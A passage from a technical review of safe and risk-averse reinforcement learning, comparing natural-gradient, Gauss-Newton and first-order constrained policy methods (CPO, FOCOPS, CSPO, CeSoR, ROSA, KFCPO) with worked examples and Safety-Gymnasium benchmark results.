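With $\eta = 0.01$, the first plain gradient update jumps past the far end of the safe interval. The slope is −90 at the start because $\Delta_K$ grows without limit as the gain approaches 0.5. A step size small enough to keep the first update inside the interval is far too small near the optimum, where $\Delta_K$ is only 1.9. The natural gradient avoids this problem by removing $\Delta_K$. Its largest allowed step size tends to 1/12, not zero, as the gain approaches 0.5.

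The old certificate covers every gain between 0.501 and 1.144, and the Gauss-Newton step gives a gain exactly at the midpoint of that range. The distance to the optimum then falls from 0.098 to 0.0065 to 0.00003, the quadratic convergence that the theorem predicts.

A full Newton step would move the gain only to 0.5028, because the second derivative of $J$ grows even faster than the slope near the limit. In this example, using the exact Hessian is safe, but dividing by $\Delta_K$ and $G_K$ works much better.

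### Whether the plain gradient is safe

In one dimension, every starting gain has a fixed step size that keeps plain gradient updates inside the limit, because a short enough step lands between the current gain and the Gauss-Newton target, where the old certificate still holds. But no single step size works for every starting gain. When the starting gain moves from 0.501 to 0.50001, the largest step size that keeps the first update inside the limit falls from 0.0086 to 0.0008. It approaches zero as the starting gain approaches 0.5.

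In more than one dimension, $\Delta_K$ also changes the direction of the step, so the one-dimensional argument no longer applies. In *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain that, for episodes of fixed length, natural gradient and Gauss-Newton steps lower the whole matrix $P_K$. A plain gradient step only guarantees a decrease in the scalar $J$, which is not enough to show that the next gain is safe.

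The 2019 paper leaves the question open. In one simulation, Zhang, Hu and Başar set the limit only 0.001% above the starting controller's H-infinity norm. They report that the plain gradient broke the limit and failed to converge even with a step size of $10^{-7}$. But they also state in the same part of the paper that all the updates converged and stayed below the limit, so this is weak evidence. The plain gradient converged in several of their other examples. They warn that shrinking the step whenever it would leave the safe set may not converge in a finite number of iterations.

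Later work does not seem to have settled the matter. *Convergence of policy gradient methods for finite-horizon exploratory linear-quadratic control problems* (2022) still describes whether the plain gradient has this property as unclear for a related problem. In *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control*, Pai, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) prove for a continuous-time version that every stationary point inside the limit is globally optimal. A plain gradient method that stayed inside the limit and converged would therefore find the best controller, but their result does not show that it stays inside. There appears to be neither a proved counterexample nor a proved step-size rule for the plain gradient in several dimensions.

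### Learning without a model

All of this assumes that the learner knows $A$, $B$ and $W$. Estimating the natural gradient from data is hard because $\Delta_K$ describes the tilted distribution, while ordinary runs of the system come from the untilted one. The logarithm in $J$ also biases finite-sample estimates.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by solving an equivalent game. An adversary chooses the disturbances to maximize the cost minus $1/\beta$ times their squared size. For a fixed controller, an inner loop learns the adversary's best strategy. An outer loop then perturbs the gains at random, compares the resulting costs, and takes an estimated natural gradient step. High-cost runs are no longer rare with the adversary playing, so the learner can estimate the covariance it needs from ordinary averages. The learner doesn't need formulas for the system, but it needs a simulator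 that accepts chosen disturbances.

Sampling errors could still push a controller over the limit. The 2019 proof does not rule this out, because the safety margin it guarantees can become arbitrarily small. For episodes of fixed length, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prove that all the controllers stay inside the limit with high probability if the estimates are accurate enough. In their proof, accumulated errors use up at most half of the starting controller's margin. They also show that, with exact gradients, steps twice as long as those in the 2019 theorem remain safe, although their convergence proof needs the shorter ones.

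The number of samples needed is proportional to $\epsilon^{-5}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance on the average squared size of $E_K$. Learning a controller for the ordinary average cost takes about $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples, but there $\epsilon$ measures excess cost.

The $\epsilon^{-5}$ figure counts only the outer loop's samples. For each of these, their theorems require the inner loop to be accurate to about $\epsilon^2$, which takes about $\epsilon^{-4}$ simulated episodes. The total therefore grows as $\epsilon^{-9}$, which is a billion episodes at $\epsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants. They left the model-free infinite-horizon version as an open problem.

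### What neural policies lose

The proof depends on a single matrix, $P_K$, that gives the future cost of every state and also certifies robustness. A neural policy in a nonlinear environment has no such matrix. A learned critic can estimate future costs, but its estimates certify nothing about states the agent has not visited.

The natural gradient in these theorems also differs from the one in TRPO or CPO. For a linear policy with small Gaussian noise of fixed size added to its actions, the Fisher matrix $F$ is proportional to the ordinary covariance of the state, not to $\Delta_K$. At $k = 0.501$, that covariance is 1.33, while $\Delta_K$ is 25.0. Dividing the gradient by 1.33 barely shortens the step, which still grows without limit as the gain approaches 0.5. With a fixed step size, the usual natural gradient can therefore overshoot just as the plain gradient does. The update that preserves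 robustness needs a Fisher matrix weighted towards bad episodes, which are the rarest in a sampled batch.

The learner must also start with a controller that meets the robustness limit. Zhang, Hu and Başar found starting controllers by random search, which took more than 90% of the running time even for a 3-by-3 gain matrix. For a neural policy, even checking whether the initial policy is robust would be hard.

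The 2019 guarantee applies when the cost and the robustness limit concern the same output, but in a constrained MDP the reward and the safety cost are usually separate. Pai and colleagues tested a natural extension of the Gauss-Newton step to separate outputs, again with a 3-by-3 gain matrix. The strictest achievable limit on amplification was about 5.24. The method converged to the optimum at a limit of 18, stayed in the safe set but cycled without converging at 14, and left the safe set at 6. With much looser limits, it also worked on larger systems. It took 0.6 seconds for a 90-by-90 gain matrix, compared with 90 seconds for a standard convex solver.

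## The view that gradients are enough

Many researchers train safe or risk-averse policies with gradients alone. They argue that repeated gradient steps can find a constrained update without a curvature matrix, and that ignoring curvature adds only a small error over a short step. They also argue that risk-averse training fails mainly because bad episodes are rare, and that second derivatives cannot fix this.

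### Solve for the probabilities, then fit the network

CPO computes its update in the space of the network's parameters, where it has to approximate the constraints and work with $F$. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) first solves an easier problem, in which the action probabilities in each state can take any values. The surrogate reward and cost are linear in these probabilities and the KL divergence is convex, so Lagrange multipliers give the exact solution.

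Let $\nu$ be the multiplier for the cost limit and $\mu$ the one for the divergence limit, as in CPO, and let $A_C$ be the advantage computed from costs. Each state $s$ then contributes

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[A(s,a) - \nu A_C(s,a) - \mu\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)}\Big],$$

where $\pi_k$ is the current policy. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to $\pi(a\mid s)$ must be the same for every action, because the probabilities have to sum to 1. Solving for $\pi$ gives

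$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_k(a\mid s)}{Z(s)}\exp\Big(\frac{A(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)}{\mu}\Big),$$

with $Z(s)$ chosen to make the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a robot currently drives fast or slowly with equal probability. Driving fast has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, and driving slowly has −1 and −2. With $\mu = 1.5$, the new probability of driving fast is 0.79 if $\nu = 0$, 0.5 if $\nu = 0.5$, and 0.21 if $\nu = 1$.

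No network will match $\pi^*$ exactly in every state, so the second step fits the network to it by gradient descent on the average divergence between the two. That loss is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_k) - \frac1\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A - \nu A_C\big] + \log Z(s).$$

The last term does not depend on $\theta$, so the learner doesn't need to compute $Z$ for the fit. It can estimate the rest from the old policy's episodes. Zhang and colleagues call this method FOCOPS, and its only other step is choosing the multipliers.

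Near the old parameters, the divergence in the loss is about $\frac12 s^\top Fs$, where $s$ is the step. If the step is short and the fit runs to completion, the step is therefore close to the CPO step, $\frac1\mu F^{-1}(g-\nu g_C)$, with a constant factor absorbed into $\mu$. FOCOPS thus uses the Fisher geometry too, but it takes many small gradient steps instead of solving a linear system.

The fit can even account for curvature that CPO's linear model leaves out, because each new gradient comes from a new point on the surrogate. In the earlier two-parameter example for CPO, where the cost limit is 25, suppose the surrogate contains all of the cost's curvature. With the same multipliers, the fit ends at $(0.030, 0.055)$ with a cost of 25.15, while CPO's step, before its line search, goes to $(0.030, 0.080)$ with a cost of 25.32.

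A defender of second-order methods can reply that bad conditioning still causes difficulty, now in the fitting step. The Hessian of the fitting loss is close to $F$, so gradient descent slows down when $F$ is badly conditioned, as on the earlier ridge, where it took 231 exact steps. On the robot tasks, FOCOPS takes at most 320 noisy steps per update (ten passes over 32 minibatches), and it stops early if the average divergence exceeds its limit.

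The multipliers are a more serious weakness. Finding their exact values would require $Z$, so Zhang and colleagues fix $\mu$ by a search before training and update $\nu$ by

$$\nu \leftarrow \nu + \text{step size}\times\big(J_C(\pi_k) - b\big),$$

kept between 0 and a cap. The exact derivative also contains the change in cost that the new policy would bring. They set this term to zero because the new policy is close to the old one, but it is the term that would let $\nu$ anticipate a violation. With their step size of 0.01, a steady excess of 2 raises $\nu$ by 0.02 per update, so it would take nine updates to reach the 0.175 that CPO computes at once in the example.

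The theory also does not fully cover the practical algorithm, because CPO's worst-case bound on the violation applies to $\pi^*$, not to the fitted network, and the closed form assumes that the current policy is safe. Still, FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO on all six speed-limited robot tasks in the paper and was not hard to tune. Removing the cap on $\nu$ lowered performance by 0.3% on average, and other values of $\mu$ lowered it by 7.4%.

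### Clipping, penalties and projections

The simplest first-order method adds a Lagrange multiplier to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. PPO works with the ratio $r = \pi_\theta(a\mid s)/\pi_k(a\mid s)$ and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(rA,\;\operatorname{clip}(r,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big).$$

With clipping, making a good action more likely stops improving the objective once the action is 20% more likely than before. This removes an incentive for large policy changes but does not enforce a limit on them, since a gradient step for one action can still change the probabilities of others. Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody has shown whether the Lagrangian version satisfies any worst-case bound on violations.

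P3O replaces the multiplier with a penalty equal to a fixed weight times the excess cost. If the weight is larger than the correct multiplier, the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) object in *CSPO* that a large weight also amplifies errors in the gradient estimate. The penalty also has a kink at the cost limit. If reward and cost both rise with slope 1 and the weight is 20, the net slope jumps from 1 to −19 as the policy crosses the limit, so a learner with a fixed step size will move back and forth across it.

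*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022) presents CUP, which first improves the reward and then projects the resulting policy back towards those that meet the cost limit. The projection-based trust-region method described earlier takes the same two steps, but CUP carries out both with gradients.

### Curvature as a small error

Belouadah and colleagues address the Lagrange multiplier's slow response, which makes the cost oscillate around the limit. Their method, CSPO, adds an immediate correction that uses only the cost's gradient.

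Let $c(\theta)$ be the excess over the limit. For a step $s$,

$$c(\theta+s) = c(\theta) + g_C^\top s + \text{error},\qquad |\text{error}| \le \tfrac L2\|s\|^2,$$

where $L$ bounds the curvature of the cost. Halving the step halves the first-order change but quarters the bound on the error, so for short enough steps the curvature is negligible.

According to the linear model, the shortest step that brings the excess to zero is $-c\,g_C/\|g_C\|^2$. Noisy gradients make it risky to aim for the limit in one go, so CSPO aims to remove only a fraction $f$ of the excess:

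$$s = -f\,\frac{c}{\|g_C\|^2}\,g_C.$$

CSPO takes this step indirectly, by adding the penalty $\frac f2 w\,[c(\theta)]_+^2$ to the PPO-style objective, with $w = 1/\|g_C\|^2$ held constant during each update. The gradient of the penalty at the starting point is the step above with its sign reversed, and the penalty temporarily raises the multiplier from $\nu$ to $\nu + fwc$. The penalty is zero whenever the policy is safe, so it doesn't change the solutions of the constrained problem. The penalty requires one extra gradient evaluation per update.

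How small is the neglected error? Substituting the step into the bound shows that the error is at most a fraction

$$\frac{f\,L\,c}{2\|g_C\|^2}$$

of the intended decrease. With an excess of 2, a gradient of length 20 and a curvature of 100, as in the CPO example, this is 7.5% for $f = 0.3$ and 21% for $f = 0.85$. The argument holds up well there, and a smaller $f$ makes it safer.

A linear model of the cost fails where the slope is small but changes quickly. Suppose the cost is the probability of a catastrophe, $1/(1+e^x)$, with a limit of 0.1. If a policy has a 99.9% chance of catastrophe, it is on a nearly flat part of this curve. The linear model gives a step of 900 in $x$, although 9.1 would be enough. The curve is flat here only because the probability cannot rise much further, which undercuts Belouadah and colleagues' reasoning that flat regions need stronger corrections. They clip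 $w$, which prevents the worst of these jumps but does not detect them.

The convergence theorem also gives a weaker guarantee for extreme risks. It assumes bounded gradients and curvature and a cap on the multiplier, and its bound on the number of iterations is proportional to $\epsilon^{-6}$. When the constraint terms dominate, the bound also grows with the seventh power of the multiplier's cap. A catastrophe that has to be ten times as rare needs a multiplier roughly ten times as large, as in Lam and Meesena's analysis, and this raises the bound by a factor of ten million. Real training may be much faster than that. But the step length that counts as "small enough" can vary greatly from place to place, which is also why step sizes fixed in advance fail on such problems.

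A second-order method could measure the error instead of assuming it is negligible. One Hessian-vector product along the planned step gives $s^\top H_C s$, where $H_C$ is the Hessian of the cost, and takes about as much compute as a few gradients. Belouadah and colleagues name curvature information about the constraint as future work. They suggest the Fisher matrix $F$, but it would not provide this information because it contains no costs.

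CSPO's experiments come close to an ablation. With $f = 0$, CSPO becomes PPO with a multiplier, and with $w = 1$ it resembles APPO, an older method that adds a quadratic penalty without rescaling it. One measure is the number of training epochs each method needs to become safe again after a violation.

| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal (navigation) | 3.1 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
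| CarButton (navigation) | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11.8 |
| Ant (locomotion) | 5.2 | 4.6 | 14.0 |
| HalfCheetah (locomotion) | 8.2 | 3.2 | 26.3 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 4.5 | 4.3 | 12.3 |

Adding a penalty to the multiplier clearly speeds up recovery, but scaling the penalty by the cost's slope does not make recovery faster on average. CSPO had fewer violations than APPO on all nine tasks, though, so the scaling may help prevent them. APPO differs from CSPO in other ways too, so a run of CSPO with $w = 1$ would be better evidence.

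As expected, larger values of $f$ on PointGoal restored safety sooner and temporarily reduced the reward. Belouadah and colleagues used 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for locomotion. A rule that sets $f$ from the size of the violation controlled costs about as well but did not consistently improve the reward.

They also compared violations where the cost was flat with violations where it was steep. On Humanoid, recovery took 2.3 epochs in flat regions and 6.2 in steep ones, with smaller gaps on Ant and HalfCheetah. They interpret the slower recovery as deliberate caution where the cost is steep. But if the cost were linear, the correction alone would remove the same fraction of the excess in both regions. The difference must come from something else, such as a stronger pull from the reward, larger violations or curvature, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

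### Too few bad episodes

The usual way to train for CVaR is to run a batch of episodes, keep the worst fraction $\alpha$ and apply a policy gradient to those. With 400 episodes and $\alpha = 0.05$, the learner uses 20 and discards 380. Greenberg et al. (2022) argue in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that this makes the gradient noisy and also prevents the learner from learning what worked in its successful episodes, which they call blindness to success.

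Their main example is a maze with a target worth 16 points. Each step subtracts one point, up to a total of 32. The short route passes through a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes an average of 32 points. Crossing the zone loses 6.4 points on average, but 76 in the worst 5% of crossings, so the short route maximizes the mean return while the long route maximizes CVaR. Early in training, however, the worst 5% of episodes are those that met a guard or never reached the target. They don't include successful episodes on the long route, so the learner cannot find out that this route works.

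In the extreme case the gradient vanishes. The estimate weights each selected episode by $R - q_\alpha$, its distance below the quantile. If more than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes share the same worst return, that return is the quantile, so every selected episode has weight zero. Greenberg and colleagues call this a tail barrier. They observed one in the maze, where 90% of episodes reached neither the guard nor the target and had the same worst return.

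A lucky batch can still contain few enough of the worst episodes for the gradient to reappear. If a fraction $\beta > \alpha$ of episodes share the worst return, the probability of seeing such a batch within $n$ updates of $N$ episodes each is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

For a million updates with $N = 400$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.25$, that is less than one in ten million.

Here, as on the plateau in Huang and colleagues' two-armed problem, changing the risk level helps and a Hessian does not. CeSoR, the remedy of Greenberg and colleagues, begins with $\alpha = 1$, so that every episode counts, and gradually lowers $\alpha$ to its target. In the two-armed problem, the mean already favours the safer arm, so a learner that starts by optimising the mean leaves the region where the plateau would form before $\alpha$ is low enough to produce it.

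The same method avoids the mean-variance trap in the two-action example. If $\lambda$ rises slowly from 0 to 3, gradient ascent from $p = 0.2$ passes $1/3$ before $\lambda$ reaches 3 and ends up always choosing the better action.

Gradual schedules can also trap the learner. Suppose the risky action has a mean reward of 1 and a variance of 1, and the other action still gives exactly 0. At $\lambda = 3$, always taking the risky action scores −2 and never taking it scores 0. But the schedule leads the learner to the risky action while $\lambda$ is small, and once the learner always takes it ($p = 1$), the slope still favours it at every later $\lambda$. In the maze too, a risk-neutral start favours the guarded route.

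For this reason, CeSoR also changes which episodes the learner trains on. A sampler learns which conditions produce bad returns, such as a high chance of a guard, and generates them more often. Importance weights correct for this oversampling. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the worst fraction $\alpha$ would reduce the variance of the gradient by at least a factor of $1/\alpha$, which is 100 at $\alpha = 0.01$. The method requires control over the training conditions, which a simulator usually allows. On the maze, a driving task and a server-allocation task, CeSoR learned faster than the standard CVaR method and reached a higher mean and a higher CVaR.

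The scarcity of bad episodes is a strong argument against estimating a CVaR Hessian from ordinary batches, because the Hessian's covariance term depends on the even fewer episodes near the quantile. It is a weaker argument against using curvature at all, since a sampler that produces more bad episodes would make the Hessian easier to estimate as well as the gradient. No experiment here compares first-order and second-order learners with equally good tail data.

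### Turning risk-averse problems into ordinary ones

Gradients have another practical advantage. Many risk-averse objectives turn into expected values after a small change, and any standard algorithm can then optimise them.

The entropic measure $\rho$ is the easiest case. Nass and colleagues write its gradient as

$$\nabla\rho = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla\log\pi\cdot\Big(-\tfrac1\beta e^{-\beta(R-\rho)}\Big)\Big],$$

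which is an ordinary policy gradient with a transformed return in brackets. They conclude that PPO and the natural gradient apply directly. They add that the formula reduces noise automatically, since it approaches a gradient with the mean return as its baseline when $\beta$ goes to zero. That is only true after subtracting a constant. At $\beta = 0.01$, the bracket is about −100 plus the usual term, and the −100 averages out but adds a lot of noise in a finite batch.

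Bad episodes are still scarce after the transformation. If returns are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the exponential weights reduce the effective sample size to about $e^{-\beta^2\sigma^2}$ times the batch size. For $\beta\sigma = 2$, a thousand episodes give an effective sample of about 18. Nass and colleagues also found that risk-averse updates always made the policy less random in their one-dimensional test problem, because the policy's own randomness adds to the risk. The learner may then settle on a policy before it has explored enough.

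*Risk-averse policy optimization via risk-neutral policy optimization* (Bisi, Santambrogio and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to other risk measures. Its method, ROSA, adds one number and holds it fixed while training the policy.

| Risk measure | Quantity whose mean the policy maximises | Best value of the extra number |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | $t - \frac1\alpha(t-R)_+$ | $t$ = the $\alpha$-quantile of the return |
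| Mean-variance | $R - \lambda(R-c)^2$ | $c$ = the mean return |
| Entropic | $-e^{-\beta R}$ | None needed |

All three quantities depend on the whole return, so ROSA adds the reward collected so far and the current discount to the agent's state. It gives the transformed return as a reward only at the end of the episode. After each batch, it updates the extra number, transforms the recorded episodes and passes them to an ordinary learner. The delayed reward makes it harder to tell which actions mattered, but it slowed learning only slightly on a small control task.

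The reduction does not smooth out the original objective. In the two-action example at $p = 0.2$, ROSA sets $c = 0.2$. The better action then scores −0.92 and the worse one −0.12, so the learner moves toward the worse action, just as direct gradient ascent does. However, whether the learner gets stuck now depends only on $c$. Solving the ordinary problem separately for $c = 0$, $0.5$ and $1$ gives best scores of 0, 0.25 and 1, so a search over $c$ finds the global optimum of 1. No local method can do this, with or without a Hessian. For a neural policy, the search would multiply the training time by the number of values tried, and each run could still end in a local optimum.

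This reduction helps a second-order learner less, because holding $c$ fixed drops the upward term from the mean-variance Hessian. Gauss-Newton methods would drop the same term.

Bisi and colleagues ran ROSA with PPO, TRPO and two other standard algorithms. On a one-step problem with a known solution, all four came close to the optimal trade-off for mean-variance and CVaR. On the small control task, TRPO found the best mean-variance trade-offs, and its learning curves were less noisy than PPO's. In the trading experiment, ROSA with TRPO beat methods designed for a single risk measure. These results support the reduction, but they don't show that plain gradients are the best way to solve the reduced problem, since TRPO uses the Fisher matrix. On a simulated walking robot, both PPO and TRPO did well with CVaR at the milder risk level but had difficulty at the stricter one. This fits the scarcity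 argument, since TRPO had difficulty even though it uses the geometry of the policy.

### Language models with an adjustable risk level

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the CVaR reduction to language models. A reward model scores each response, and the training objective subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model. An earlier method, RA-RLHF, ranks the sampled responses and trains on the worst ones, with a separate model for each risk level. Liu and colleagues train one model that receives $\alpha$ as an input, so a user can choose the risk level after training.

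A second, small network predicts the threshold $t$ for each prompt and risk level. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a response that scores above the threshold pushes $t$ up with weight 1, and one that scores below pushes it down with weight 9. These updates balance when a tenth of the responses score below $t$. The language model is trained with a policy gradient that gives each response with score $G$ the weight $t - \frac1\alpha(t-G)_+$, plus a correction for the penalty.

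Every response above the threshold gets the same weight, however good it is. On average, the policy therefore still learns only from the bad tail, and the method does nothing specifically to prevent blindness to success. This problem is probably less severe here than it would be for a robot, because responses are easy to sample, their scores rarely tie exactly, and the experiments used no risk level below 0.1.

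Liu and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a nonsmooth stationary point, where a generalised gradient that remains defined at kinks is zero. The error after $T$ updates is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many updates. A first-order guarantee has the advantage that it can include CVaR's kink, whereas Pachal and colleagues' second-order theorem excludes CVaR. But a plateau or the worst mixture of two actions can also be a stationary point, and Liu and colleagues' theorem does not rule out converging to one.

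The main experiments used a model with 70 million parameters, trained at $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the levels in between. On a harmfulness benchmark at $\alpha = 0.2$, where higher scores are better, this model scored 8.54. A model trained by RA-RLHF for that level scored 8.58, and one trained for $\alpha = 0.9$ scored 5.57. Making the model adjustable added about 1% to its parameters and 8% to its training time. Liu and colleagues report that larger adjustable models, with 2.8 and 8 billion parameters, also came close to models trained for a single level.

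They also trained separate models with their own gradient at each fixed risk level. These beat RA-RLHF's models in most cases, which suggests that learning a threshold makes better use of the tail samples than ranking each batch. None of the methods they compared uses second derivatives, so the experiments don't show whether curvature would improve the result. At 70 million parameters, the full Hessian would have about $5\times10^{15}$ entries, so a second-order method would have to rely on Hessian-vector products or, like CAPO, on the last layer alone.

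## What the measured comparisons show about accuracy, safety and cost

Safe reinforcement learning has a common set of test tasks, so researchers have compared trust-region and first-order methods on the same simulated robots many times. Steps based on the Fisher matrix $F$ seem to cause fewer constraint violations than clipped gradient steps, and on small networks they take very little time. There is much less evidence that a more accurate estimate of $F$ would make training safer. These comparisons don't test the objective's Hessian, because the methods described as second-order all use $F$.

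### The tasks and the cost limit

OpenAI released the Safety Gym tasks in 2019, and most recent papers use their successor, Safety-Gymnasium. In the navigation tasks, a robot with a simulated distance sensor moves around a flat arena. The Point robot can turn on the spot, while the Car robot has two independently driven wheels and has to steer. In the Goal task, the robot must reach a marked area without touching hazards. In the Button task, it must press the highlighted button while avoiding hazards, wrong buttons and moving obstacles called gremlins. In the velocity tasks, walking, hopping or swimming robots earn reward for moving forward, and each time step above a speed limit adds 1 to the constraint cost.

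The usual limit is an average cost of 25 per episode. In a velocity task with 1,000-step episodes, this lets the robot exceed the speed limit 2.5% of the time. The limit is only a convention, and some papers set it lower. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) uses 5 for velocity tasks and 10 for navigation, and Wagner and colleagues use 0.

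When Wagner and colleagues relaxed the limit from 0 to 15, the share of CPO's episodes without any violation fell from 99% to 54% on Car Circle, where the robot must circle without leaving a marked strip. On the Swimmer velocity task, it fell from 99% to 0.1%.

### Results since Safety Gym

CPO did poorly in early benchmarks. Ray, Achiam and Amodei published a comparison using Safety Gym in 2019, and Ji and colleagues later ran others using Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe, a library of safe-learning algorithms. Lim and Yoo (2025), in *KFCPO*, summarise these studies as showing that CPO and its relatives often exceed the safety limit when the robot has many inputs or sees only part of its surroundings. They point out that this contradicts the original CPO paper, of which Achiam was also lead author. Belouadah and colleagues cite the 2019 study as evidence that simpler first-order methods can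 do as well or better.

Three recent papers reran many of these methods. In the table, "Lag" means a Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, PCPO is the projection-based variant of CPO, and dashes mark gaps in the comparison. The update time excludes collecting episodes and is presumably in seconds.

| Method | Uses $F$ | Tasks within limit 25, of 8 (Milosevic and colleagues) | PointGoal return / cost, limit 25 (Belouadah and colleagues) | Harder PointGoal return / cost, limit 0 (Wagner and colleagues) | Update time per epoch (Wagner and colleagues) |
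|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Yes | 3 | 22.6 / 26.9 | −1.5 / 9.3 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | Yes | 5 | 19.8 / 27.1 | −1.6 / 18 | 5.7 |
| TRPO-Lag | Yes | 7 | – | 0.1 / 17 | 5.9 |
| C-TRPO | Yes | 5 | 19.3 / 24.8 | −2.5 / 8.7 | 3.3 |
| SB-TRPO, no critic | Yes | – | – | 2.4 / 18 | 0.3 |
| PPO-Lag | No | 4 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 2.8 / 42 | 69.8 |
| FOCOPS | No | 3 | 15.6 / 30.8 | 6.5 / 88 | 53.5 |
| CUP | No | 3 | – | 7.2 / 110 | 84.6 |
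| P3O | No | 6 | – | 0.1 / 36 | 78.1 |
| CSPO | No | – | 23.8 / 23.7 | – | – |

The counts in the third column exaggerate some differences, since CPO exceeded the limit by less than 1 in two of its five failures. On the harder PointGoal task with a limit of 0, every method that uses $F$ kept its cost at or below 18, while the first-order methods in the table ended between 36 and 110. CPPO-PID, a first-order method outside the table that adjusts its multiplier more responsively than PPO-Lag, reached 17. But CPPO-PID, CPO, PCPO and C-TRPO all had negative returns, so the robot tended to move away from its goal. Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between each update and the reward gradient on Car Circle. It was mostly 60 to 70 degrees for SB-TRPO, but mostly around or above 90 degrees for CPO and C-TRPO, so those two methods were in recovery for much of training.

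First-order methods can also meet the usual limit of 25. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, CSPO stayed within it on all nine tasks, C-TRPO on six and PPO-Lag on five. CSPO had some extra tuning, with one recovery parameter value for navigation and another for locomotion.

### The same multiplier with different steps

The comparison between TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag comes closest to a controlled test of the Fisher geometry. Wagner and colleagues gave both methods' Lagrange multipliers the same starting value and learning rate, but TRPO-Lag takes one natural-gradient step per update, while PPO-Lag takes many clipped gradient steps.

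At a cost limit of 0, TRPO-Lag had a lower average cost than PPO-Lag on all seven tasks (17 against 42 on PointGoal and 16 against 54 on CarGoal, for example), but a lower return on six of them. The trade-off was less severe at a limit of 25. In Milosevic and colleagues' results, TRPO-Lag accumulated 18% to 54% less violation than PPO-Lag on the four navigation tasks and earned a higher return on three of them. On the four locomotion tasks, it accumulated less violation on two and more on the other two.

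These results favour the Fisher step, at least for navigation, but they don't isolate its effect. In the runs at a limit of 0, the target divergence per update was 0.02 for PPO-Lag and 0.01 for TRPO-Lag, so TRPO-Lag also had a smaller trust region.

In a cleaner ablation, Milosevic and colleagues trained CPO and C-TRPO with and without C-TRPO's rule for recovering to 80% of the limit. C-TRPO without the rule still accumulated less violation than CPO with it, so adding the barrier term to the matrix helps by itself.

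On three of the four locomotion tasks, the full C-TRPO method's cumulative violation was 70% to 91% lower than CPO's. On the four navigation tasks, it was 35% lower on one, 3% lower on two and 4% higher on the last. Both methods ended above the limit on three of these four tasks. C-TRPO may help less in navigation because collisions are rare, whereas speeding in the locomotion tasks is frequent, so the cost gradient in the barrier term is noisier in navigation. Consistent with this explanation, violations increased when Milosevic and colleagues added noise to C-TRPO's cost estimates on the Ant velocity task.

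### KFCPO: a different approximation of the Fisher matrix

Lim and Yoo blame CPO's violations partly on the conjugate gradient method, which stops after a fixed number of iterations and so only approximates the natural gradient. Their method, KFCPO, instead uses Kronecker factors (K-FAC), which have an explicit inverse. They describe KFCPO as the first use of K-FAC in safe reinforcement learning.

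For each minibatch, KFCPO computes one natural gradient for the reward and another for the cost. To save time, it recomputes the eigenvectors of the Kronecker factors only every ten steps. It keeps separate factors for reward and cost, which is odd because the Fisher matrix $F$ contains neither, so the two exact matrices would be identical. The factors can differ only through sampling, or if the code weights the log-probability gradients by something that depends on reward or cost.

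The running average of the factors is another reason to doubt the estimate's accuracy. As printed, the formula gives the newest minibatch a weight of 0.95, so the estimate effectively averages over about 1.1 minibatches. If the code reverses the weights, as is likely, the estimate averages over about 39.

KFCPO then blends the two natural gradients according to how close the policy is to the limit. If $\bar c$ is the current average cost and $b$ the limit, the weight on the cost gradient is

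$$w_c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\bar c-\lambda b)}},$$

and the reward gradient gets $1-w_c$. Here $\lambda$ is a fraction below 1 that places the midpoint under the limit, and $k$ sets how sharply the weights change. With $b = 25$, $\lambda = 0.8$ and $k = 1$ as illustrative values, the cost gradient gets a weight of 0.7% at a cost of 15, 50% at 20 and 99.3% at 25.

Let $u_r$ be the natural-gradient direction that raises the reward and $u_c$ the one that lowers the cost. If they are more than 90 degrees apart, KFCPO first removes the part of $u_c$ that opposes $u_r$:

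$$u_c^\perp = u_c - \frac{u_c^\top u_r}{\|u_r\|^2}\,u_r.$$

The projection protects the reward but reduces safety. For example, if $u_r = (1, 0)$, $u_c = (-1, 0.2)$, the cost is 25 and $F$ is the identity, the blended step with the projection lowers the cost only about a sixth as much as a step of the same length without it. If the two directions are exactly opposed, $u_c^\perp$ is zero, leaving only a small step that raises both the reward and the cost. Lim and Yoo acknowledge that some conflict can remain and argue that the small weight on the reward keeps it harmless near the limit. However, KFCPO then rescales the step to fill its trust region, which undoes the effect of a small weight unless a cap limits the scaling factor.

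The last component of KFCPO is a rollback, which cancels a minibatch update if the KL divergence between the new and old policies exceeds 0.005. The description doesn't make clear whether the "old" policy is the one just before that update or the one at the start of the epoch. Each step is already scaled down by the minibatch's share of the data, and KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the step size, so a minibatch with 1% of the data should use only one ten-thousandth of the allowed divergence. The rollback would therefore almost never trigger unless it measured the total change since the start of the epoch.

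### What KFCPO's results support

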